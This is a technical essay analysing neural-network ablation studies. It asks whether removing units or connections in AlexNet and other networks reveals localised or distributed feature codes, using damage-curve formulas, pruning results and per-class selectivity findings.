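In a convolutional layer, node knockout also removes weights in groups. A conv_4 filter applies a three-by-three kernel to each incoming map, so removing a map removes all nine weights in that kernel, while synapse knockout scatters its deletions over all the kernels. Removing a kernel's nine weights together adds more noise than removing nine scattered weights if the kernel's weights make contributions of the same sign, and less if those contributions cancel.

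Cheney and colleagues report enough data to compare the two layers at the bottom of the network, though they didn't make the comparison themselves. Removing half of conv_1's filters disables 153,600 of conv_2's weights and leaves top-5 accuracy below 0.04, while deleting 153,600 of conv_2's weights at random leaves it at 0.607. At least in these layers, then, removing units does more harm even when the same number of conv_2's weights is lost, so a mismatch in the number of connections lost can't explain the difference.

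Even with the better match, the gap between the two knockouts doesn't show that features are stored in individual units. It shows only that each higher unit draws on several lower units rather than one, and we would expect this equally from a distributed code and from a localised code whose features combine many simpler ones.

### Shrinkage, and what happens if you correct for it

The worked example doubled the surviving signals, but Cheney and colleagues did not rescale theirs. In their experiment, removing half of a layer's weights also halved its sums on average, while the biases in the layers above stayed the same. Without the doubling, the reader in the first example receives about 0.5 instead of 1. This error is far larger than the noise, which falls to 0.005 for synapse knockout and 0.05 for node knockout.

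Some of the measured harm may therefore come from weakened signals rather than lost information, and multiplying the signals in each layer by a single factor might undo it. If this rescaling restores the accuracy, the network still stored the features after the units were removed.

Brains with Alzheimer's disease lose synapses, and the remaining ones grow, so the total synaptic area at first stays about the same. Horn, Ruppin and colleagues modelled this in *Neural network modeling of memory deterioration in Alzheimer's disease* (1993). They deleted synapses from a model of memory and multiplied all the remaining weights by a common factor that kept each neuron's average input at its old level. This delayed the loss of memories considerably.

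Horn, Levy and Ruppin (1996), in *Neuronal-Based Synaptic Compensation*, give the best factor for that model as 1/q when a fraction q of the synapses remains, the same correction as in the example. They saw two drawbacks to using one factor everywhere, which are that neurons may lose different shares of their synapses and that a real neuron has no obvious way of detecting the loss across the whole network. So they let each neuron adjust its own factor until its input returned to normal. In simulations with 1,000 neurons and 100 stored patterns, this local rule worked at least as well as setting each neuron's factor to 1 divided by the fraction of its own synapses that survived.

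The factor 1/q is not always right, though. In a second type of memory network, deletion led to false states with too much activity, and smaller factors worked much better. AlexNet could have a similar problem if noise turns on units that should be silent, because multiplying by 1/q would then amplify the false activity along with the signal.

Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't always prevent damage from lost connections. Mizutani, Noguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Schizophrenia-Mimicking Layers Outperform Conventional Neural Network Layers*, trained image classifiers normally, then masked part of one layer's weights and scaled up the rest to keep the sum unchanged, without retraining. A network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 512 units, tolerated the loss of about 60% of the connections between those layers. It was much more sensitive with 64 or 128 units per layer.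 In a convolutional network for small colour photographs, the error grew almost in proportion to the share of weights masked in a dense layer near the output, despite the rescaling. The study didn't test removing units, so it doesn't show how rescaling would affect the difference in harm between removing units and removing connections.

Smaller summed inputs are probably not the main reason that removing units does more harm than removing connections in AlexNet. Deleting half the weights of conv_3 halves that layer's sums on average, yet the network loses less than 10.5% of its performance. Removing half the filters also halves the average input to the next layer, but does much more harm. The upper layers evidently still work fairly well with weaker signals. Repeating both knockouts with rescaling would settle the question. For node knockout, the rescaling would have to be applied in the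 next layer, which receives the silenced units' output.

### Why worst-case bounds don't explain the ordering

There is also a theory of how much damage a network can tolerate without retraining. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, consider a network that approximates some target function to within an error of ε′, when the application only needs an error of at most ε. The difference, ε − ε′, is slack that failures can use up. With a single hidden layer whose units output values between 0 and 1, a crashed unit (one whose output drops to 0) changes the network's output by at most its outgoing weight. If w_m is the largest such weight, N_fail crashed units change the output by at most N_fail × w_m. The network therefore stays within ε as long as

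N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

With ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.02 and every outgoing weight at 0.01, any eight units can crash. If the output depends on one unit with a weight of 1, the bound is 0.08, so it allows no crashes. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, meaning some choice of units and input reaches it.

In deeper networks, the error can grow as it passes through later layers. Each layer multiplies it by at most the product of the number of working units, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for a rectifier). A failed connection changes the sum in the receiving unit, which changes that unit's output by at most the steepest slope times the change in the sum. The error then spreads in the same way as an error in any other unit.

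These are worst cases, so they do little to explain the AlexNet result. In the worst case, synapse knockout is at least as harmful as node knockout of the same size, because every node knockout is also a possible synapse knockout. Deleting every weight leading into 30% of a layer's units, for example, deletes 30% of the layer's weights. Node knockout does more harm in AlexNet when the deletions are random, and randomly deleted weights almost never concentrate on a few units in this way.

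El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, move from the worst case to the average and extend the formula to rectifiers. Their motivating example is a chip of 150 neurons that might lose 50 of them in orbit, which leaves about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations to test. They find that the robust networks are those with small, evenly distributed weights. But their experiments cover only crashed neurons, because they treat synapse failures as mathematically equivalent to failures of related neurons. That equivalence is fine for setting a limit, but it ignores the difference in harm between removing neurons and removing synapses at random.

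### Pruning, where researchers choose what to remove

Pruning deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster while losing as little accuracy as possible. Mao, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Regularity of Sparse Structure in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared pieces of four sizes at equal shares of weights removed: single weights, rows within a kernel (which they call vectors), whole kernels and whole filters. They always deleted the pieces whose weights had the smallest total size. They worked in stages with further training, on the same schedule for every size of piece, so these networks could recover as they shrank. The results for the three smaller sizes, as top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, were:

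| Network | Convolutional weights kept | Single weights | Vectors | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24.8% | 80.41% | 79.94% | 79.20% |
| VGG-16 | 23.5% | 90.56% | 90.48% | 89.70% |
| GoogLeNet | 38.4% | 89.40% | 89.11% | 88.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 92.34% | 92.26% | 92.07% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.1% | 92.21% | 91.89% | 91.56% |

Larger pieces do worse in every network, but the differences are small. Removing whole filters was a different matter. AlexNet lost nearly 1% of its accuracy in the very first stage of filter pruning, while the finer methods sometimes improved it slightly at that point. (The small differences in the last three networks owe something to their design. Many of their kernels are a single weight, so that pruning a kernel and pruning a weight are then the same thing.)

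This result agrees with the AlexNet knockouts, but it adds very little support for the idea that units store features. Any set of filters is also a set of weights, so the least harmful set of weights can't do more harm than the least harmful set of filters with the same number of weights. With perfect selection, pruning single weights would therefore do at least as well as pruning filters in every network, however the network encodes features. Selection by magnitude is imperfect, so the result wasn't guaranteed, but it was to be expected.

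Pruning three quarters of AlexNet's convolutional weights, chosen individually, did not lower its accuracy below the 80.3% that Mao and colleagues reported for the unpruned network. Randomly deleting only half the weights in conv_1, without retraining, reduced AlexNet's performance by two thirds. Careful selection and retraining explain this difference, so neither pruning result can substitute for a knockout.

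Dropout and its variant DropConnect, which sets random weights to zero instead of switching off units, raise a similar problem because they apply the damage during training. The variance formulas from the start of this section apply to a single training step of each, but the weights keep adjusting under the damage, and the network ends up suited to the kind it trained with. Comparing the accuracy of a dropout network with that of a DropConnect network would therefore show which kind of noise helps training more, not which kind of damage does more harm to a finished network trained with neither, as AlexNet's convolutional layers were.

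### A spiking network in which the ordering reverses

The experiment closest to a repeat of the AlexNet comparison used a very different kind of network, a spiking network, in which units build up a voltage from their inputs and send out a brief pulse when it reaches a threshold. In *Locally Connected Spiking Neural Networks for Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saunders, Patel and colleagues (2019) trained one to recognise handwritten digits with about 93.5% accuracy. They then deleted synapses or neurons at random, five times for each condition, without retraining. They removed a neuron by setting all its incoming synapses to zero, as Cheney and colleagues did.

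The network still classified nearly 90% of the digits correctly after losing half its synapses, and nearly 60% after losing 90% of them. After losing 90% of its neurons instead, it classified just under 80% correctly. At that level of damage, losing connections was clearly worse than losing the same share of units.

This is probably partly because Saunders and colleagues didn't rescale the surviving weights. A neuron with a tenth of its synapses gets about a tenth of its usual input, so many neurons would seldom reach the threshold. After neuron deletion, each surviving neuron still has its full input and fires normally. By the variance formula alone, node knockout should be the noisier treatment, because the network's learned weights can't be negative and the contributions to a unit therefore don't cancel.

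Neurons that receive input from the same patch of the image also inhibit one another, so usually only one of them stays active. When a deletion removes the neuron that usually wins, another with a similar preference can take its place. The damaged neurons are in the output layer, where their pulses count as votes for a digit. No further layer loses the same inputs at once, so the shared errors that make node knockout so harmful in a deep network cannot build up.

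## What the shape of the damage curve shows about localised and distributed codes

Removing whole units does more harm than removing an equal share of connections, but we would expect this from either a distributed or a localised code. Cheney and colleagues also argue from node knockout alone. In conv_2 to conv_5, accuracy falls almost in a straight line as they remove more filters, which they think further supports the idea that nodes represent features. Many other codes also give a straight line, and a code with one feature per unit often doesn't, though you might well expect one if each filter took one feature with it.

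### From a straight line to features in units

Cheney and colleagues put the argument in one sentence and leave the steps to the reader. They are presumably these:

1. Each unit represents a feature that no other unit represents.
2. Removing a share p of the units therefore removes a share p of the features.
3. Accuracy falls in proportion to the share of features lost.
4. Accuracy should then fall in a straight line, and in AlexNet it nearly does.

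Inferring the claim about units from the line also requires assuming that other codes would give curves of a different shape.

If each feature is stored in a single unit, knocking out a share p of the units removes a share p of the features, on average over many draws. It is much less clear that accuracy falls in proportion to the features lost. It does in the output layer, where the right answer for each image depends on a single unit. But recognising a bus in a photograph might depend on hidden units for wheels, windows and a flat front. If the network needs all three, losing any one causes an error, whereas if any one is enough, the network fails only after losing all three. Pickett (1952) similarly allows that, in rats, destroying the discrimination that a sensory area provides weakens a habit only to the extent that the habit depends solely on that discrimination.

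Proportional loss also fits badly with what Cheney and colleagues infer from synapse knockout. They argue that a typical feature draws on several lower-level features, and that most of these would be enough without the others. For conv_4, the lower-level features are the outputs of conv_3's filters. If most of those can stand in for one another, removing a few of the filters should reduce accuracy only slightly, and the curve should start out nearly flat. Cheney and colleagues say the redundancy is only partial, which reduces the conflict, but partial redundancy gives no particular reason to expect a straight line.

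### The curves that simple codes predict

Suppose a knockout removes each unit in a layer with probability p, and the network classifies an image correctly as long as it can still detect one particular feature. Expected accuracy then depends on how the layer stores that feature.

- If a single unit holds it, the feature survives with probability 1 − p.
- If k units each hold a copy, the network loses the feature only when all k units go, which has probability pᵏ. That leaves 1 − pᵏ.
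- If the feature needs all of m units, every one of them has to remain, which has probability (1 − p)ᵐ.

These rules also combine. An image that needs two features, each held in two copies, stays correct with probability (1 − p²)².

| How the layer holds what an image needs | Formula | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 − p | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Three copies | 1 − p³ | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.657 |
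| Three units, all needed | (1 − p)³ | 0.343 | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Two features, two copies of each | (1 − p²)² | 0.828 | 0.563 | 0.260 |

The values are shares of the images that the intact network classifies correctly. Multiplying AlexNet's values by 0.791 gives shares of all images, and its chance level of 0.005 is too low to matter here.

Only 1 − p is exactly straight, but (1 − p²)² is easy to mistake for a straight line. Fitting a line to it at steps of 0.1 in p gives an r² of 0.979, which is higher than the 0.963 that Cheney and colleagues report for conv_2 to conv_5. Their value covers four layers at once, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fit that good can't rule out that the network holds two copies of everything it needs.

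The formula (1 − p)ᵐ has a different ambiguity, because a distributed code and a localised code can both produce the same curve. The formula applies when one feature is a pattern over m units that the network can't read if any of them is missing, and such a code can be distributed. It also applies when an image needs m separate features and each has its own unit, which is a localised code.

### The steep fall in conv_1

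Removing 30% of conv_1's filters reduced AlexNet's performance by over 70%, and removing 50% reduced it by over 95%. This steep early fall resembles (1 − p)ᵐ with a fairly large m. Solving 0.7ᵐ = 0.3 gives m = ln 0.3 / ln 0.7 ≈ 3.4, and solving 0.5ᵐ = 0.05 gives m ≈ 4.3.

One value of m therefore fits only roughly. Both estimates of m are minimums, because Cheney and colleagues write "over" 70% and "over" 95%, so 4.3 could be right for both. But m = 4.3 predicts a loss of about 78% at 30% removal, which would be odd to describe as "over 70%". The overall bend of the curve agrees better with 4.3. A straight line fitted to (1 − p)^4.3 at steps of a tenth has an r² of 0.713, and the reported value for conv_1 is 0.715.

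Cheney and colleagues suggest that the first-layer filters depend on one another, and an m of 4.3 indicates how strong that dependence might be. Removing one filter from the intact 96 would reduce accuracy by about 4.3/96 of its value, or 4.5%, compared with 1% if accuracy fell linearly. Under the formula, almost no accuracy is left to lose once only ten filters remain. This matches their description of a large fall when the layer is nearly intact and very little effect when it is already sparse.

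The shape of conv_1's damage curve could arise in at least two ways. Several filters might jointly carry each feature, so that the layers above have to compare their outputs. Or each filter might carry its own feature, and recognising an object might take about four of them. Cheney and colleagues count the straight line in the higher layers as evidence that individual nodes store features and treat conv_1 as different, but conv_1's curve is just as compatible with dedicated units.

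Damage to brains can follow a similar formula. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, cite an analysis by Thurstone in which rats' rate of learning one maze varied with the sixth power of the amount of intact cortex. If the relationship is simply proportional, destroying a fraction p of the cortex leaves (1 − p)⁶ of the normal rate, so a 20% lesion would leave about a quarter. Several earlier studies had found that the harm increased sharply when lesions reached about 15 to 20% of the cortex. Lashley and Wiley pointed out that this might be a real threshold or a smoothly accelerating curve that only looked like one. None of the studies had enough animals to settle it. The lesion sizes were also uncertain. According to Gruevska, Buytendijk objected that burning away cortex could destroy more tissue than a microscope reveals, a problem that doesn't arise when units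 are deleted from an artificial network.

### How any code can give a straight line

There is a more general way to see why the shape of the curve says so little about the code. Take an image that the intact network gets right, and remove a layer's units one at a time in random order. Let the image's tolerance, T, be the share of units gone when the network first gets it wrong. Ignoring images that later become correct again,

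accuracy at p = intact accuracy × share of images with T > p

where the share is an average over removal orders. The slope of the curve at any point shows how many images have a tolerance near that value. The curve is straight whenever the tolerances spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reason for the spread.

A code with one unit per image meets this condition because that unit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the removal order. If k units each hold a copy, the network fails only when the last copy is removed, so tolerances cluster near 1 and the curve begins with a plateau. If the network needs all of m units to recognise an image, it fails when the first of them is removed, so tolerances cluster near 0.

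A distributed code can meet the condition too. In a layer with thousands of units, for example, each class might turn on a random half of them, so that every unit is active for about half the classes. If the output layer scores each class by adding up the active units in its pattern, the right class scores well above any other class, whose pattern shares only about half of the active units. Removing a share p of the units shrinks this lead to about 1 − p of its original size, and with so many units it hardly matters which ones are removed.

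The output units' biases don't shrink, however. Suppose they give the strongest rival class an advantage of 10 over the right class. A clear photograph that gives the right class a lead of 40 before biases are added stays correct until 75% of the units have gone, when the lead is down to 10. A murky photograph with a lead of 12.5 fails once 20% have gone. The tolerance T, the fraction of units that can be removed before a photograph is misclassified, is therefore 1 − 10/lead. If the photographs' tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, accuracy falls in a straight line, even though no unit has a feature of its own. A localised code with three copies of each feature, meanwhile, keeps 97% of its accuracy when 30% of the units are missing.

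Dedicated units give a straight line only if each image depends on exactly one unit, which is hard to believe of convolutional filters. This weakens a possible defence of Cheney and colleagues, that dedicated units need no tuning while a distributed code needs the photographs to vary in just the right way. The distributed code doesn't need such precise variation either, because the measured curve is only nearly straight, and any broad spread in the photographs' tolerance to damage would produce it.

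Some of Lashley's successors in psychology made a similar point about his rats, according to W. W. Norton's textbook account. They argued that running a maze involves touch, smell, hearing and vision, so the rat learns many separate associations in different parts of the brain. A larger lesion would remove more of them, so performance would fall with lesion size even if each association were stored in one place. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have since largely abandoned the localised view in favour of a distributed one, but a gradual decline under random damage would not be enough to justify this.

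Saunders and colleagues take a plateau under neuron deletion as a sign of redundancy. Their spiking network had 150 neurons for each patch of the image, and removing 90% of them left about 15 per patch and cut accuracy from about 93.5% to just under 80%. If the network held each digit's features in k copies, kept its usual accuracy as long as one copy remained, and otherwise guessed among the ten digits, its accuracy after the deletion would be 0.935 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. To match this result, k would have to be about 17. That is possible, but the network chooses a digit by adding up the neurons' votes, and a clear majority would usually remain clear after the random removal of 90% of the neurons, even if no two neurons had the same filter.

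The comparison in Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, is more informative, because they knew how their networks differed. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 31 (like hours on a clock with 31 of them). Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, while a modified training rule spread it over about 254. Both versions learned the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues then deleted neurons without retraining and measured the normalised area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 80% deleted, which is in effect the average accuracy over that range:

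| Order of deletion | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Strongest outgoing weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |

A straight line from full accuracy to zero would score 0.6, so under random deletion both networks stayed above the line on average. Spreading the computation more widely made the network more robust, but one random-deletion score alone would hardly have been enough to tell which kind of network it came from. Deleting neurons in order of connection strength, strongest first, distinguished the networks much better. Even the concentrated version used far too many neurons to count as a localised code, so these scores don't show how a network with dedicated units would respond to deletion.

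### The plateau under synapse knockout

In conv_2 to conv_5, deleting connections does little harm until a large share of them is gone. Cheney and colleagues suggest that several connections may carry the same information about a feature, or that a unit may rely on only a subset of its incoming connections.

Reliance on a fixed subset of weights doesn't explain the plateau, because random deletion removes each important weight with probability p, however many unimportant weights surround it. If a unit needs five particular weights, it keeps all five with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is only 3% at p = 0.5, so the curve would fall steeply from the start. Reliance on a subset could explain the plateau only if many different subsets would work, in which case the connections are redundant.

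Redundancy among lower-level features produces a plateau, by the formula 1 − pᵏ. The shrinkage described earlier also produces one when the next layer averages out most of the noise, even if no feature is duplicated. An image then stays correctly classified until its lead shrinks to the level where a rival overtakes it. If most images have leads well above that level, they tolerate a lot of damage, and the curve stays nearly flat over a wide range of damage. Each connection could still carry information found in no other connection.

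The same effect can make the node curve slope where the synapse curve is flat. For example, an image might stay correct as long as it keeps at least 30% of its original lead. With half the layer removed, it keeps 50% on average, which is 20 percentage points above that threshold. If synapse knockout adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the image practically never fails. If node knockout adds ten times as much noise, as in the earlier example with 100 inputs per unit, the margin is only one standard deviation, and the image fails in about 16% of draws. With 60% of the layer removed, it fails in about 30% of draws under node knockout and still practically never under synapse knockout. A difference in noise alone can therefore turn a plateau into a gradual decline, even though the network and its code are the same.

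Accuracy keeps falling during synapse knockout as long as some images reach the limit of the damage they can tolerate at each step. This would happen even in a network with perfect copies of every feature. If each feature had three copies, each lost independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − p³, which falls as p rises. Cheney and colleagues therefore cannot infer from the fall in accuracy at almost every step that no two features carry exactly the same information.

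### Repeating the knockout on the same images

Average accuracy doesn't show which images the damaged network misclassifies. Cheney and colleagues report no results for individual images or classes, so the tests below are inferences from the formulas, not findings about AlexNet.

Toxicologists face the same problem when a dose of poison kills half the fish in a tank. *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival Under Dynamic Chemical Stress* (Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues, 2013) compares two explanations. Each fish may have its own fixed threshold, or all the fish may be equally sensitive and die by chance. Suppose 100 fish receive a dose that kills 50, and the survivors recover fully and then receive the same dose again. The second dose kills none if thresholds are fixed, because only the hardier fish remain, but it kills 25 if death is by chance. Ashauer and colleagues think the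 truth is usually somewhere in between.

To distinguish localised from distributed codes, researchers can remove a random half of a layer's units, record which images the network misclassifies, restore the units, and repeat with a new random half. Suppose the network misclassifies half the images in each round. If each image depends on one unit, a quarter of the images should fail in both of the first two rounds, and only about one in a thousand should stay correct through ten. If the code is distributed and it hardly matters which units are removed, the same murky photographs fail every time, so half the images fail in both rounds and half stay correct through all ten.

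Let f be the average share of images that fail in one draw, and F the share that fail in both of two independent draws. The ratio

R = (F − f²) / (f(1 − f))

is 0 if every image has the same chance of failing in each new draw, and 1 if the same images always fail. With f = 0.5 and F = 0.4, for example, R is 0.6, which would mean that an image's own tolerance explains more of the failures than the luck of the draw does.

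Networks are better suited to this test than animals. *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide* describes an experiment in which Sowa and colleagues gave beetles repeated doses of insecticide. In a *Correspondence* on that experiment, Ashauer (2024) cautioned that either explanation can fit the same deaths, depending on how quickly the animals are assumed to clear the poison or repair the damage. Reloading a network's original weights removes this uncertainty because it undoes all the damage between draws.

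A low R would show that each image depends on few units, but not that each of those units has its own feature. An image that needs four units with overlapping roles would also fail or survive depending on which units a draw removes. To separate these cases, you could look for images that repeatedly fail in the same draws and check what they have in common. If one unit detects wheels, buses and bicycles should tend to fail together when that unit is removed. If the units take part in many unrelated features, the images that fail together should have no obvious visual property in common. This check is less decisive than R, because a network may well use properties that people don't recognise.

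Removing two units together is another way to test whether features are stored in individual units. If each image depends on one unit, the harm from removing both units should equal the sum of the harms from removing each alone. It should be greater if the units are copies of each other, and smaller if some images depend on both. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found pairs of units in a small handwritten-digit classifier whose joint removal did more harm than the two single removals combined, so at least those pairs don't fit the hypothesis that each unit stores a feature no other unit can replace.

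*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) comes closest to the repeated test, reporting each class's average loss of accuracy over 100 random removals of half the units in a layer. In one network, class 7 lost the most and class 3 the least, which the study attributes to the network using more of its capacity for class 7. But the averages hide how the loss varies between removals, which is the most useful evidence. An average loss of one half could come from a class with one dedicated unit, which would lose nearly all its accuracy in about half the removals and almost none in the rest, or from a class with a widely distributed code, which could lose about half its accuracy every time.

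## What removing one unit does to particular classes

Cheney and colleagues removed random shares of a layer and scored AlexNet on all 1,000 classes together. In 2018, two groups removed units one at a time instead. One found that units with a strong preference for one class matter no more than other units, while the other found that removing a single unit can badly damage the network's recognition of a class. Both findings can be correct, because a unit can be vital to a few classes and still barely affect overall accuracy.

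### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested a dense network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. Residual networks, or ResNets, have shortcut connections that carry activations past some of the layers. Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by holding its activation at zero, then measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

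They compared this damage with the unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ−max is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on buses and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

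When a dataset has many classes, a unit can have a selectivity close to 1 without being exclusive to one class. If a unit responds equally to 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, perhaps the ones with wheels, and doesn't respond to the rest, then μ−max is 49/999 of μmax, or about 5%, and the selectivity is 0.91. A unit that responds equally to five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and not to the others, has a selectivity of only 0.38.

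A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal did. Morcos and colleagues measured the relationship with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rank orders and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did very little. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) concludes that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons whose activity makes no obvious sense.

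Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also captures some of the information a unit carries about several classes. But they did not measure selectivity for features smaller than a class, such as wheels or fur, and they say their conclusion might not extend to those.

### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with partly or wholly shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between an image and its label, so the network can only memorise the labels. They removed units in ten random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell much faster in these networks than in networks trained on the true labels.

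The pattern also appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same layout trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

Morcos and colleagues describe the fragile networks as more reliant on single directions, but a memorising network need not keep each image in one unit. They attribute the fragility to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity, which makes removing a random unit more likely to disturb something the network needs. Memorising networks also lost more accuracy when random noise was added to all the units at once, so their fragility is not specific to single units. How steeply accuracy falls under node knockout therefore depends on both how much the network has memorised and how it arranges its features.

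### Damage to one class at a time

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units in the same way as Cheney and colleagues, but recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They trained both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and, separately, on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in conv5 of the Places version of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much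 as 1 point.

These losses barely change the average because each class makes up only 1/365 of it. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Together, the two classes account for roughly half of the 0.2-point drop. Removing a unit also slightly raises accuracy on some classes, which offsets part of the loss on others.

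This also helps to explain why Morcos and colleagues found so little damage from removing selective units. If a unit's output is already zero for an image, setting it to zero changes nothing. A unit with a selectivity of exactly 1 outputs zero for every image outside its class, so removing it can only affect images of that class. In a network with 365 equally common classes, that lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of the class. Removing a less selective unit can lower overall accuracy more because the unit is active on more images.

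### How much of the largest drop is chance

Picking out the most damaged of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of removing a unit. The removal makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and in a class with few test images these changes can add up to a sizeable loss by chance. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test images per class for Places, while Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report 100 for their version of Places.

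Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of images, with gains and losses equally likely in every class. In a class of 200 images, about eight answers change, and the net change has a standard deviation of √8 images, or 1.4 percentage points. Across 365 classes, the largest drop is typically about 2.9 standard deviations. Removing a unit with no special role in any class would therefore appear to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class by about 4 points. With 100 images per class, the drop would be about 6 points.

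With 200 images per class, chance alone would produce a typical largest drop of 10 points only if removing the unit changed about 23% of the answers. With 100 images per class, the figure is about 12%. Either seems a lot for one unit among 256. Chance probably explains why some units had a drop of more than 10 points, but it is unlikely to explain why more than half of them did, and it can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points. Researchers could avoid the problem by using half of the images to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure that drop.

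Zhou and colleagues have further evidence that the drops are real, because the class that each unit's removal damages most is more predictable than it would be by luck. They trained a simple statistical model to predict this class using the units of three copies of the network, then tested it on two other copies. The model was right about 38% of the time when it used class selectivity, and 39% when it combined selectivity with other measures. Guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time if every class were equally likely to be the worst hit.

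Researchers disagree more about how well a unit's selectivity predicts the size of the drop. Zhou and colleagues call the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier experiments with Morcos and colleagues, report a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. They interpret the results as showing that some highly selective units are critical for particular classes, but many are unimportant. Barrett and colleagues have the stronger argument, but a weak correlation is compatible with very large losses from removing individual units.

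### From one unit to twenty

Zhou and colleagues then removed several units per class, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced the network's accuracy on that class. Removing the five most damaging units lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number of units at random made a negligible difference. They appear to have chosen the units using the same images on which they measured the damage. If so, the losses are somewhat inflated, because each step would favour units whose removal happened to hurt accuracy on those particular images.

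Bau and colleagues avoided this by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on separate validation images. They studied VGG-16, trained on Places, and removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 of them. For each class they tested how well the network could tell it from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger sets gave these results:

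| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing a class's twenty most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

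This is strong evidence that a class depends mostly on a small part of the layer, but it does not show that each class has units of its own. With 365 classes and twenty important units for each, there are 7,300 pairings of a class with an important unit, spread over only 512 units. The average unit is therefore among the top twenty for about 14 classes, so the layer uses a distributed code for classes.

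The code for features such as snow could still be more localised. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes match recognisable concepts more closely than other units, as you'd expect if they carried features that many scenes share. One unit responds to aeroplanes, although Places has no aeroplane label. A threshold on that unit's activation alone separates ImageNet's aeroplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy. But other units also match aeroplanes, so that unit doesn't carry the feature alone.

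The small size of these sets explains why removing a few random units does so little. Twenty units drawn at random from 512 include, on average, fewer than one of the twenty that matter most to a given class. Removing half the layer at random would remove about ten of each class's twenty. If AlexNet's upper layers are similar, Cheney and colleagues' large random knockouts would have damaged most classes together and so lowered overall accuracy.

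### Are units special, or would any direction do?

Removing a unit takes one dimension out of a layer's activity. Perhaps removing any one dimension would damage a few classes just as badly. To find out, Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of the layer's units. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Take the activations of the layer's units as a list of numbers, and multiply it by a random rotation matrix. This gives an equally long list in which each number is a different weighted combination of all the units.
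2. Set one number in the new list to zero.
3. Apply the inverse rotation and pass the result to the next layer.

Rotating the activations and then applying the inverse rotation restores them exactly, so only setting a value to zero in between changes them. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1. One possible rotation turns them into 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.8. Setting the 2.6 to zero and rotating back gives 1.44 and −1.08, so removing this random direction changes both units. Ablating the first unit instead would give 0 and 1, which leaves the second unit unchanged.

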